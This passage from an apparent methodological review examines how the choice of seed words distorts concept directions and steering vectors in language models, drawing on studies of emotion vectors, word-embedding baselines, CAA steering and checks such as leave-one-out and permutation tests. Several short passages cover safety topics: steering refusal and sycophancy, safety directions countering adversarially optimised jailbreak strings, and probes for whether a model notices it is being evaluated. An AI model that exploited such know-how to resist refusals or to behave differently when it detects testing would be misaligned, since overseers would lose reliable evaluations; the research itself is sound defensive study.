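| GloVe | 0.84 | 0.75 | 41.5% | 27.7% |
| Word2Vec | 0.87 | 0.78 | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| fastText | 0.88 | 0.80 | 51.1% | 31.4% |

Always guessing the most common emotion would be right 11.2% of the time. The vector for "afraid" can pick out many stories about fear that don't contain the word, because it lies close to other words in them.

The ban on emotion words therefore does not fully control for vocabulary. For example, in Barenholtz's description, one of the original stories for "desperate" is about a man who faces arrest, has lost his job and has been left by his wife, and it contains many words that often occur near "desperate". The same problem appears in text written without such a ban. Static vectors reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.82 on Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions. When Barenholtz removed every comment with an emotion word, a synonym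 or a related form (about a quarter of the data), the AUROC only fell to between 0.78 and 0.81.

There are no language-model scores for the same stories, so these scores don't show how much a language model would add. The pain sentences of Tagliabue and colleagues allow that comparison. On sentences not used to build the direction, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.88 for static vectors, 0.91 to 1.00 for the 25 language models and 0.73 for keyword counts. The language-model figures are slightly inflated because they come from the best of many layers.

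The static pain direction scored only 0.66 to 0.71 at separating sentences about pain from sentences about intense positive experiences, while every language model separated the two. The static direction presumably picks up words for strong sensations, which occur in both. On everyday statements, where such words are rare, it scored 0.82 to 0.88. In static vectors, too, the similarity between pain and fear depends on the baseline, so that pattern alone is not evidence about language models.

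A baseline of this kind gives a lower limit on what word associations can achieve. If it passes a test, that refutes the claim that only a model with a concept of emotion could pass. The language model may still pass in a different way, since two detectors can agree on most stories while relying on different information. The baseline also doesn't address two of the strongest results in the emotion study, because an averaged word vector barely changes when a dose changes and involves no computation that a researcher could steer.

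Barenholtz used a more direct method on a different kind of probe, one that predicts a place's coordinates from its name. The method estimates which part of Llama-2's activations is predictable from static vectors, then removes that part. This lowered the share of the variance in latitude and longitude that the probe explained from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, while removing random parts of the same size made almost no difference. Applied to a probe for honesty or fear, the same subtraction would measure how much of the accuracy depends on information that word associations already contain. The result would need cautious interpretation, because meaning and vocabulary overlap and the subtraction removes whatever they share.

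### What the network adds to its own word vectors

Hollowell made a closer comparison for emotion, using Gemma's own input embeddings, which no layer has processed, instead of a separate set of static vectors. Hollowell averaged the embeddings over each regenerated story and built the 171 emotion vectors in the usual way. The table compares these vectors with those from layer 31 of 46. The first two rows give the correlation of the two main axes with human ratings of 45 emotions.

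| Measure | Input embeddings | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| First axis and valence | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Second axis and arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Cosine of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cosine of "joyful" and "happy" | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Much of the arrangement of the emotions is present before the network processes the text. Stories about being afraid and being scared already share most of their words, so finding "afraid" next to "scared" is not evidence that the model has understood the stories. By layer 31 the correlation with valence has risen by half, so context also contributes to that correlation.

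Arousal looks like the exception. Hollowell concludes that the network has to build it, but the network may only make an existing difference more prominent. The value of 0.18 is for the second axis alone, and in the layers before the 27th, Hollowell found that arousal matched the first or third axis better. Earlier research that both Hollowell and Barenholtz cite recovered human arousal ratings from static word embeddings, although not from their leading axes. Removing the neutral-dialogue axes also widens the contrast. Without that step, the correlation with arousal rises from 0.28 to 0.62. Fitting a direction to the arousal ratings at both levels, and testing it on emotions left out of the fit, would show more clearly what the layers add.

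### Where the vectors peak

The tokens on which a vector scores highest can also show what it responds to. Hollowell ran Gemma on 47,274 documents unrelated to the stories and found the highest-scoring token for each of the 171 emotion vectors. For 90 of them (52.6%), that token was a number, a punctuation mark, white space or a function word. Many of the numbers were part of placeholders such as "NAME_1", which had replaced people's names in a set of chat logs.

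Structural tokens tend to get extreme scores even on random directions. When Hollowell put 200 random directions through the same procedure, 66.0% of their peaks fell on structural tokens, compared with 51.5% for the emotion vectors. The emotion vectors therefore peak on content words modestly more often than random directions do. The 51.5% is a minimum estimate of their misplaced peaks, because Hollowell did not judge whether the remaining content words fitted the emotion.

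Among the 20 highest-scoring documents for each emotion, 148 in total contained the emotion word, and it was the highest-scoring token in only 9 of them. The vectors could still be responding to vocabulary, because an activation also carries information from earlier tokens. Scherbakov and colleagues measured this in Qwen3-8B on 3.3 million story tokens. The correlation between a token's score and whether the word itself was typical of one side of the concept pair fell from 0.36 near the first layer to 0.075 at the output. The correlation with the preceding words was 0.44 in a later middle layer. From the seventh block on, punctuation marks carried the clearest signal.

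A peak on a comma can therefore come from the emotional words just before it. The position of a peak shows where the model keeps the information, but it is very weak evidence of whether that information came from vocabulary or from the meaning of the sentence.

Reading the whole passage around a peak is more useful, as a failed probe in the emotion study shows. Sofroniew and colleagues trained the probe on dialogues to detect a speaker's emotion even when the speaker hides it or talks about something else. It chose among 15 emotions, so guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. On new dialogues from the same source, it was right 39 to 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue. On ordinary documents its scores were very low, and the passages with the highest scores had little to do with emotion. The researchers suspected that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues. Its accuracy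 on the new dialogues did not reveal the problem, because those dialogues had the same quirks.

Hollowell applied the same check to the story-based vectors, and they did better. Their top passages were mostly emotional, though "desperate" and "surprised" had some odd ones, including a combustion engine patent that came up for both. The stories used to make each vector also scored at least one standard deviation above ordinary text on it, with a median of 2.08, but this result is less informative than the first because the vector was made from those stories. Both results would also be expected from a probe that simply detects emotional vocabulary well, but they make it unlikely that the vectors merely capture quirks of Claude's fiction.

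### Replacing the telltale words

If a direction depends on a few telltale words, replacing those words should change it. Scherbakov and colleagues tried this on ten concept pairs in Qwen3-8B. For each pair, they ranked the English words by how many more stories contained them on one side than on the other, and took the 30 most distinctive words from each side. They replaced all 60, wherever they occurred, with neutral nouns such as "thing", "place" or "matter", and built the direction again. As a control, they replaced 60 other words instead. The table starts with the direction that changed most. Its two middle columns give the cosine similarity to the original direction in a middle layer:

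| Concept | Distinctive words replaced | Other words replaced | AUROC of word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian push | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Universalism | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Legalism | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AI as co-author | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Self-care | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Unit and dimensional analysis | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Self-preservation | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Excessive validation | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
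| Empathy for the vulnerable | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Trust in government | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Eight of the ten directions turned by 11 to 20 degrees (cosines of 0.98 to 0.94). "Utilitarian push" turned by 39 degrees, so a large part of it depended on a small set of words. Yet word counts had separated its two sets of stories less well than those of seven other pairs. How well word counts separate two sets of stories is therefore a poor guide to how much a direction depends on its most distinctive words.

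The result rules out the possibility that most of the directions depend on a few dozen words. Scherbakov and colleagues take it as a sign that the directions capture the concepts and not only their characteristic vocabulary, but the procedure leaves much of that vocabulary in place. It replaces only whole words, so a story that loses "survival" can keep "survive" unless that form is also on the list. Phrases and sentence patterns also remain. A language model can also guess many of the missing words from their surroundings. For example, in the invented sentence "I am so thing, it was my fault", the second half suggests that "thing" replaced "sorry".

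The words that remain can also separate the stories by themselves. Suppose that word-count scores follow a normal distribution with equal spread on both sides, and that the two averages lie D standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(D / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The median AUROC of 0.986 corresponds to a D of 3.1. If the words contribute independently, their contributions add up in D². Replacing words that account for half of D² then reduces D to 2.2, and the AUROC is still 0.94. Even if the 60 words accounted for 80% of D², the rest would give an AUROC of 0.84. Classifying the altered stories by their word counts would show how much vocabulary is really left, and would be cheap.

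The control also probably replaced fewer words in total, because its words only had to appear in five stories, while the distinctive words had to appear in many. Part of the larger turn from replacing the distinctive words could therefore come from the extra filler in the text.

Switching languages is a more drastic way to change the words. In the tests on separate groups of stories, directions built without one of the five languages classified stories in that language almost perfectly. A list of English words could not do that for Mandarin. However, a multilingual model gives a word and its translation similar activations, so a direction could still respond to Mandarin words for apologising. The test therefore rules out dependence on particular word forms, but not on words with particular meanings across languages.

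### Requests with misleading wording

A researcher can write texts in which the cues point to the wrong answer, instead of removing cues one by one with no clear place to stop. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, did this with probes for what a user's request requires of an AI agent. One probe predicts whether the request needs outside information, another whether it needs processing such as a calculation, and a third whether it changes something, as a booking does. The probes use the activation at the last token before the model replies. The researchers trained both the probes and text-only classifiers on 1,600 requests.

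They then tested all of them on 220 requests with misleading wording. One request says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests looking up a live inventory, but the answer is in the request. The table shows how often all three answers were right, where guessing would give 12.5%:

| Classifier | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
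|---|---|---|
| Probes on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Counts of words and word pairs | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| The same plus sequences of letters | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| E5 sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |

Probes on three other models scored between 58 and 62% on the misleading requests. The probes' advantage over the text classifiers grew from at least 8 points on ordinary requests to about 22 on misleading ones, as expected if the probes use information beyond the wording. But the probes' accuracy fell by a third, so they also use the wording. E5, a neural network that processes words in context, did no better than word counts, so processing context is not enough to resist misleading words.

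Two features of the test favour the probes. First, GPT-5 wrote the requests, and Choo and colleagues kept only those that Claude Sonnet 5 labelled as intended without seeing the intended labels. This tends to remove requests that language models misread. Second, the label for changing something depends by definition on the literal verb, so "find a hotel" never counts as a booking, even if the user wants to book one. The probe was right on 97% of the requests that targeted this label, but a probe that had learned only a list of verbs could also do well on them. The other two labels give better evidence of whether the probe reads the concept. The Llama probe was right on 73% of the requests that targeted the need for outside information, compared with 65% for the best text classifier. For processing, the figures were 67% and 56%.

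A comparable test for the 171 emotion vectors would need, for instance, cheerful stories full of words for illness and death, and sad stories set at a wedding. The dose prompts are a limited version of this test.

### Choosing a deeper layer

Researchers often record activations from the middle or later layers, hoping that these layers represent meaning rather than wording. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. They used sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a sentence that shares most of the original's words but means something else. A layer passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the third sentence.

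In Llama and Gemma models, failures occurred at every depth, though less often in late layers. They were most frequent in the middle layers, even though a linear probe had the most trouble recovering the exact token at about the same depth. Being unable to recover the words from an activation therefore doesn't show that they have stopped influencing it. Models trained specifically to compare meanings did almost perfectly when the third sentence only changed a name, but still had difficulty when it changed an attribute or a relation, such as who does what to whom.

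Rizwan and colleagues compared whole activations, but a concept direction picks out only one component of an activation and could in principle avoid the components that carry shared wording. Their result is therefore a reason to test a deep layer for vocabulary cues, but it does not prove that a given probe at that layer depends on those cues.

### Concepts with exact definitions

Mathematical concepts, unlike emotions, have agreed definitions against which a vector can be checked. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, built vectors for 201 mathematical concepts, such as group, ring and metric space. A language model wrote up to 90 texts for each concept. It was instructed not to name the concept, but did so in 38% of the texts. Each concept's vector is the average activation at the last token of its texts minus the average over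 all concepts.

The vectors separated texts about a concept from all others with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.79, while word statistics of the same texts reached 0.98. The word statistics covered the whole text and the vectors only its last token, and texts that name their concept are easy to classify by word counts. The gap therefore doesn't show that the activations contain less information than the words. Texts about one structure scored higher on the vectors of structures that are closely related by definition, but this pattern disappeared after Gangloff subtracted what the word statistics predicted. The vectors also failed to reflect which of two related structures includes the other (every ring is a group, for example, but not the reverse), with results close to chance in all four models.

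The models do represent some of what these vectors miss. Gangloff trained a probe to tell true statements of the form "x is a c" from false ones. The hardest false statements are near misses, in which x belongs to a broader class but not to c. For example, "S₃ is an abelian group" is false, although the symmetric group S₃ is a group. On near misses about structures absent from its training, the probe reached an AUROC of about 0.85 in a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 in a 32-billion-parameter one. A probe on word counts reached 0.20 with new structures and 0.58 with new objects, so it had learned nothing useful about membership. Vocabulary cannot explain the first probe's results, because the separate words of a sentence are not enough to tell that S₃ is not abelian.

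That probe detects whether a statement is true and does not give a direction for a particular concept. To find such a direction, Gangloff returned to the difference in means but used new seed texts, which were questions such as whether S₃ is an abelian group. The direction is the average activation at the object's name when the object belongs to the structure, minus the average when it doesn't. On questions about new objects, it separated members from non-members with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.89, compared with 0.44 to 0.52 for the original concept vectors. On longer texts that never name a structure, its AUROC was 0.73 to 0.89, but it got at most two of the six closest comparisons right.

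## What the choice of words does to steering

A direction that partly encodes vocabulary or formality can still be a good probe. It is riskier for steering, because the researcher then adds every part of the direction to the model. Suppose that v = s + b, where s is the shift that the concept causes and b is everything else that the seed list brought in. The probe's score (apart from scaling) and the steered activation are

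h · v = h · s + h · b

h′ = h + αs + αb

When a direction is used as a probe, an unwanted component b affects the results only if the texts differ along b. For example, a direction for admitting mistakes may partly encode apologies. If none of the tested texts contains an apology, h · b is about the same for all of them, and a suitable alarm threshold can correct for it. Steering with that direction adds αb to the model's activations on every text, so the model may start to apologise when it has no reason to.

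A larger α increases both parts by the same factor. If b is perpendicular to s, the unintended push is tan θ times the intended one, where θ is the angle between v and s. The earlier estimate of θ for a direction from one story generator was 21 degrees, which gives a ratio of 0.38. For a typical direction from only 8 stories per side, the ratio is about 1.1.

Later layers can dampen a push, so its size only roughly predicts its effect. In the tenth block of Qwen3-8B, Scherbakov and colleagues found that the feed-forward part produced an opposing push 0.34 times as large as the original when the original was along a random direction, but only 0.19 times as large when it was along a concept direction. The dampening was weakest for directions along which the model's activations vary a lot on ordinary text. Random errors from a short word list may therefore fade more than a systematic error such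 as formality, which the model represents.

### Steering from several words to one

AutoLexSteer, which builds its contrasts from lists of clues, shows how a vector depends on the word that the researcher subtracts. Wang and colleagues chose 15 common nouns as targets, including "bank", "clinic" and "guilt". For each target, they took related words from WordNet, a dictionary that links words by meaning. They then used GPT-4o to select the words that a player of a guessing game might confuse with the target, excluding synonyms. For "bank", the source words were "treasury", "lender", "brokerage", "exchange" and "fund".

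GPT-4o then wrote 500 pairs of clue lists for each source word. The researchers filtered out clues that gave the answer away, vague clues such as "thing", lists of unequal length and near-duplicates. They also dropped pairs whose two lists a classifier could not tell apart using the model's activations, which favours contrasts the model already represents. About 130 pairs remained.

The vector from "treasury" to "bank" worked on sentences that the model would have completed with "treasury". When the model would have written "lender" or "branch", the output changed to another related word instead of "bank". The automatic judge's scores averaged 0.66 out of 2 on sentences that suited the source word, about half the average for sentences that already suited the target word.

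Vectors towards the same target from different source words had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 to 0.4. Geometry makes this unsurprising. If two vectors run from the source words s₁ and s₂ to the same target and both have length L, then

‖s₁ − s₂‖² = 2L² (1 − cos)

A cosine of 0.5 means that the two source words are as far from each other as from the target. At 0.35, they are 14% further from each other than from the target. Subtracting "treasury" makes a different contrast from subtracting "lender", and GPT-4o also wrote new clues for "bank" each time. Sampling error probably matters less, since the vectors from two lists of 130 pairs would have a cosine of 0.93 even with an r of 10.

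Averaging the vectors strengthens what they have in common. If each consists of a shared part and an unrelated part of its own, and any two have a cosine of ρ, then the average of k vectors has a cosine with the shared part of

√[kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)]

With ρ = 0.35, this is 0.59 for one vector and 0.85 for the average of five. The averaged vectors raised the score from 1.28 to 1.46 on sentences that suited the target. They also scored 0.59 on sentences for related words that Wang and colleagues had held out, so some of the effect carried over to new source words. Side effects grew but stayed small, with the score on unrelated sentences, where the target word should not appear, rising from 0.18 to 0.23.

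Wang and colleagues also steered two behaviours. For refusal, they subtracted "comply", "explain" and "roleplay", and for honesty "sycophantic", "hedge" and "sidestep". They compared the results with Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), a difference in means over multiple-choice questions answered with and without the behaviour. The judge again scored from 0 to 2 how clearly Llama-3.1-8B showed it:

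| Prompts | Behaviour scored | No steering | CAA | Clue lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Refusal | 0.46 | 1.36 | 1.66 |
| Harmless requests | Refusal | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Leading claims by the user | Honest correction | 0.39 | 1.24 | 1.54 |
| Reasonable opinions | Disagreement | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

Both kinds of seed list produced the wanted behaviour, but CAA increased the refusal score on harmless requests by 0.50, while the clue lists increased it by only 0.20. A developer who tested only harmful requests would have missed this difference. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording, because the clue-list vectors also average three contrasts. Wang and colleagues call these results preliminary.

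### Seven prompt types for the same behaviour

Rewording the prompts around the same questions can also change the direction a lot but leave its average effect much the same. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built CAA vectors for 36 multiple-choice behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Their seven prompt types were different combinations of a filled-in answer, an instruction that encourages or discourages the behaviour, and five worked examples. They used 250 questions to build each vector and 500 to test it, always testing in the same plain format.

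Steering was measured by how much it raised the difference between the model's raw score for the wanted answer and its raw score for the other one. Vectors from all seven prompt types raised this difference on average, and none clearly did best. But vectors built from the same questions with different prompt types had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Sampling error cannot explain the low values, because vectors built with the same prompt type from repeated samples of 200 to 500 questions had similarities above 0.99.

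Steering moved about a third of the individual answers the wrong way, from 3% for the best behaviour to 50% for the worst. A vector that pushed answers up or down at random would also move 50% the wrong way, so for the worst behaviour steering was no more consistent than chance. The count includes very small shifts, so far fewer than a third of the answers may have changed.

Braun's follow-up thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, attributes the failures mainly to how the model represents the behaviours rather than to the training prompts. Its evidence is that all seven prompt types tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. This is a reasonable reading, but all seven types share the same questions, so a flaw in the questions would also make them fail together.

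Agreement among the training differences best predicted steering success. It was measured as the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference dᵢ and the finished vector. For a long list, this average is about 1/√(1 + r), where r is the same noise-to-signal ratio that determines how many examples a direction needs. The thesis confirmed the link by adding examples gradually and finding that vectors for the more steerable behaviours stabilised after fewer examples.

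Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the analysis to six newer models and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was the signal-to-noise ratio

SNR = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖² / (tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋)

The denominator sums the variance within the two sets, so for unmatched lists this is 1/r. It had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, defined as how steeply the model's preference for the wanted answer rises with α. The correlation held after controlling for dataset or layer.

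Vector length can explain part of such a relation, since a longer vector changes the activations more at the same α, and the thesis found larger activation differences for the more steerable behaviours. But length alone would not explain why agreement among the differences also predicted a smaller share of answers moving the wrong way.

High agreement is no evidence that the list captured the right concept. Bhattarai and Alhanai also created artificial activations with a known true direction, where the signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the vector matched that direction. In that simulation, however, the other features varied at random in both sets. If every honest text in a real list is also more formal than its partner, formality lengthens the difference in means. This raises both the agreement and the signal-to-noise ratio but turns the vector away from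 honesty.

### Side effects on related concepts

Some unintended effects would remain even with a perfect list, because the concepts overlap. People who rate a thing as soft tend to rate it as kind too. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for this overlap in the input embeddings of three Gemma 3 models. They built 28 directions, such as beautiful–ugly and kind–cruel, each from ten pairs of antonyms. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the cosine similarity between two directions had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly people's ratings on the two scales were correlated.

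They then steered single words. They added a direction to a word's embedding at 35% of the embedding's length and scaled the result back to its original length. If the word starts out perpendicular to both scales, its cosine similarity with the steered scale becomes

0.35 / √(1 + 0.35²) = 0.33

and its similarity with any other scale becomes 0.33c, where c is the cosine similarity of the two scales. The side effect should therefore be roughly proportional to c.

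To measure these side effects, the researchers asked the model which word in each of ten antonym pairs it associated more with the steered word, presenting each pair in both orders. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to associate it with "kind". Across all pairs of scales, the side effects grew in proportion to the cosine similarity between the scales. They averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned scales in the 1-billion-parameter model, and were smaller but still clear in the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models.

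Steering usually changes middle-layer activations at many positions, not the embedding of one word, so the same proportion may not hold for steering. If it does, the effects could be large. Among the directions that Scherbakov and colleagues built in Qwen3-8B, warmth versus coldness has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with empathy versus indifference and 0.85 with care versus harm, compared with a median of 0.16 with all the other directions.

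A researcher can reduce the overlap, but this may change the concept. Kozlowski and colleagues whitened the embeddings, which is known to reduce side effects, but this lowered the correlation between the words' positions and human ratings by about 20%. Choosing a contrast set involves the same trade-off. If the controls for a pain direction include fear, steering with it would presumably cause less fear, but it might no longer push the model towards pain in the ordinary sense.

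### Vectors that carry the question format

Braun and colleagues tested all their vectors in one format, so prompt types that looked equally good in that format might behave differently in others. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, built vectors in one format and applied them in another. They studied seven relations between words, such as antonyms and plurals, in four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The seed prompts gave examples of a relation as open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, or multiple-choice questions in English.

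Each vector adds up the outputs of a few attention heads. Function vectors use the heads whose outputs most helped the model answer when inserted into a scrambled prompt. Concept vectors use the heads whose outputs for the same relation were most similar across formats. In every model, the top 20 heads of each kind had at most 4 in common.

The test prompts mixed examples of one relation with English–French translations and then gave a new word. When the word was "salty" and the other relation was antonyms, Llama 3.1 70B without steering gave a probability of 49% to the beginning of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which token gained most from each vector, and by how many percentage points:

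| Format of the seed prompts | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open questions in French | "su" (from "sucré", French for "sweet"), +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice in English | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector from French prompts pushed the model towards a French antonym, and the one from multiple-choice prompts pushed it towards the bracket that begins those answers. This is a single example at a favourable layer, but it fits the wider results. Function vectors had a stronger effect when the formats matched, while concept vectors had a weaker but more consistent effect across formats. Some of this consistency arises because Opiełka and colleagues picked the heads for their agreement across the same formats. Concept vectors had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples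 of the relation.

Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular across question formats. The model may represent "antonym" separately in each format, but the low similarity could also result from the lack of a contrast set. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, function vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, largely regardless of the relation, so about 90% of their squared length is common to the format. Even if the part specific to antonyms were identical in open and multiple-choice questions, it would add only about 0.1 to the cosine similarity. Subtracting each format's average function vector before steering would show how much of the French and the brackets comes from this common part.

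### Counting words in the output

Word lists can also distort the evaluation of steering. An easy way to check whether steering worked is to count words associated with the concept in the model's output. Scherbakov and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B for 20 concept pairs. For each pair, they left out 68 common words and selected the 20 words that appeared in many more stories about the concept than about its opposite.

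They compared the counts with a steering score. A judge model rated from 0 to 2 how well a response expressed the concept (c), how relevant it was to the prompt (i) and how fluent it was (f). The score is the harmonic mean

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

or 0 if any rating is 0. A fluent, relevant response that expresses the concept only somewhat thus scores 1.5.

| Steering strength α | Share of concept words | Steering score |
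|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87% | |
| 0.1 | 2.26% | 1.19 |
| 0.25 | 2.83% | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 3.99% | 1.35 |

Between strengths of 0.25 and 0.5, the share of concept words grew by 41%, while the steering score rose by less than 2%. Across the 20 pairs, the increase in concept words had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the steering score. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, so the true correlation could be absent or fairly strong. This result does not justify replacing the judge with a word count.

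The count of concept words can mislead because a model that repeats itself may use the same word many times. At a strength of 0.5, 17% of Qwen's responses were highly repetitive when it was steered towards the concept, and 47% when it was steered towards the opposite. A word can also appear in the wrong sense. When Wang and colleagues steered from "treasury" to "bank" with the simple embedding difference, Llama continued a sentence about public reserves with "bank of the river". The count can also miss a concept that is present. When steered towards terseness, Llama answered one request with "I can't help with that", which is terse but contains no word about brevity.

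The count is also circular, because the 20 words come from the same stories as the vector. A vector that carried mostly vocabulary could score very well. A judge model avoids this circularity but can still give credit for words alone. In a separate test with much stronger steering in seven languages, the judge rated only one of 20 concepts as expressed at the two highest strengths. It was "uses first-person", and the model's responses had collapsed into a repeated "I". Rating fluency separately, as Scherbakov and colleagues did, helps to catch such cases.

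### Does successful steering validate a list?

Steering is stronger evidence than probe accuracy that a direction matters to the model, because it changes what the model does. But many directions can produce the same change. For a small push, the effect on a measured output is about

α (g · v)

where g is the gradient, which describes how sensitive the output is to each entry of the activation. Two vectors with the same g · v have the same effect on that output, however different they are otherwise. If g = (1, 0, 0), the vectors (1, 3.6, 0) and (1, 0, 3.6) work equally well, yet their cosine similarity is 0.07, as low as the lowest value that Braun and colleagues found. Their effects along the other two axes become visible only if someone measures another output. Steering with emotion vectors leaves a similar ambiguity, since many of them may work through pleasantness alone.

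Part of a steering effect may not depend on the concept. Scherbakov and colleagues added safety-related directions to models to counter character strings optimised to make them answer harmful requests. In Qwen3-8B, this lowered the average harmfulness score from 0.53 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random directions of the same length lowered it to 0.38, so disturbing the model could by itself account for about a third of the improvement. In Llama-3.1-8B, the safety directions lowered the score from 0.34 to 0.20 and random ones only to 0.33, which is better evidence that the content of the directions mattered.

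A probe's accuracy does not show which parts of its direction drive the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a truth probe in Gemma 2 9B while the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few features from a set of 16,384 learned directions. It ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance alone would give about 0.6.

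They then removed sets of features from the activations and counted how often the model's answer switched:

| Removed from the activations | Answers that switched |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen by alignment with the probe and activity | 17.6% |
| 16 features near the top of both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features to which the answer was most sensitive | 5.4% |
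| 16 random features | 0.8% |

The probe is better than the small overlap suggests. Removing its whole direction switched 18% of the answers, so the model does use something along it. The ranking by alignment did poorly because it doesn't account for how active a feature is, and a rarely active feature has little influence on the answer. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, 16 features had nearly the same effect as the whole direction.

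The switched answers do not show that the direction represents truth. In a test on 800 statements, removing the 16 features near the top of both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. The share of correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. This would also happen if the features just made the model more likely to answer "True", whatever the statement. Repeating the test with a code that changes the answer word on each trial, as in Jayabahu's game, could distinguish the two explanations.

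## How to check whether a result survives another list

A direction can classify and steer well and still depend on the particular seed words used to find it. To test for this, a researcher has to change the words, whether by dropping one or by replacing the whole list with one that somebody else wrote. The checks that take less work are worth running first, but they miss errors that all the words on a list share.

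### Keep the rest of the method fixed

Before changing any seed words, the researcher should write down every other choice, such as the layer, token position and baseline, and keep them fixed. Otherwise a change in the result could come from the method instead of the words. Jeong (2026) found an extreme case in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*. Jeong had Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B write stories for the same 20 emotion words and built the vectors in two ways, which differed in eight choices: the number of prompts, the number of samples, random or deterministic generation, text length, token position, layer, chat format and baseline.

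Jeong then computed the cosine similarity between every pair of emotions in each version. The rank correlation between the two sets of cosines was 0.019 in Mistral and 0.033 in Llama, so the two versions gave almost unrelated rankings of which emotions are alike. When Jeong used one fixed method on existing passages, agreement among five model families ranged from 0.74 to 0.92.

Jeong changed all eight choices together, so the values near zero don't show that any single choice has that large an effect. One version used fifty stories per emotion and the other apparently only one, so much of the disagreement could be sampling error. With the r of about 10 from the story data, the formula for sampling error gives a cosine of only 0.28 between directions from one text and from fifty. The paper also describes the numerical precision of one version inconsistently, and changing precision alone made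 a clear difference in both models.

### Leave one item out

Leaving out one seed item at a time shows whether the result depends on a single word or pair. Each time, the researcher rebuilds the direction from the remaining items, then compares the new direction and its scores on test texts with those from the full list.

The cosines will nearly always look high, because the two lists share all items but one. For n pairs, the expected value is

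√[(1 + r/n) / (1 + r/(n − 1))]

With eight pairs and an r of 10, the direction from the full list and the direction with one pair removed have a cosine of 0.96, although two independent lists of eight pairs would agree at only 0.44. It is therefore more useful to remove each pair in turn and look for one whose removal changes the direction much more than the others. This check can miss a fault that several pairs share, because if the words in three pairs also differ in formality, removing one pair leaves two with the same fault.

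### Resample the items

Resampling estimates how much the direction would change with other items from the same source. Splitting the list into random halves is cleaner than a bootstrap, because the halves don't overlap. If directions from the two halves have a cosine of a, two full-length lists from the same source should agree at about

2a / (1 + a)

so halves that agree at 0.50 imply an agreement of 0.67 for full lists.

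The result of this check depends on what the researcher resamples. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied probes meant to detect whether a model registers that someone is testing it. Such a probe takes the average activation on prompts that announce an evaluation and subtracts the average on prompts that read as ordinary use. Noël wrote six wordings of each kind, paired them in all 36 ways, and put the same task texts into every pair.

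Directions computed from separate halves of the task texts had a cosine of 0.9995 when the wording was fixed, but directions from different wordings had a cosine of 0.37. A researcher who resampled only the task texts would have concluded that the direction had almost no error. Each text appears on both sides of the contrast, so its effect mostly cancels. Even a single text gave a direction with a cosine of 0.99 to the one computed from all the texts.

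### Permute the labels

A permutation test checks whether the association between the words and their labels could be due to chance. The researcher shuffles the labels "honest" and "dishonest" among the words many times, rebuilds the direction each time, and counts how often a shuffled version does as well as the real one. With eight words, there are 70 ways to assign each label to four of them, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. If the words are matched in four pairs and the researcher swaps labels only within pairs, there are 16 arrangements, and the lowest possible p-value is 1/16, or about 0.06.

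Every shuffle uses the same words, as in the permutation test of the WEAT, so the calculation includes only words the researcher chose. To extend the result to other honesty words, the researcher would have to draw the list at random from a defined population of them, but researchers normally pick words that seem suitable. A list about sincerity and a list about factual accuracy could both reach a p-value of 0.014 and still give very different directions. Adding near-synonyms would lower the p-value further without testing any new kind of word.

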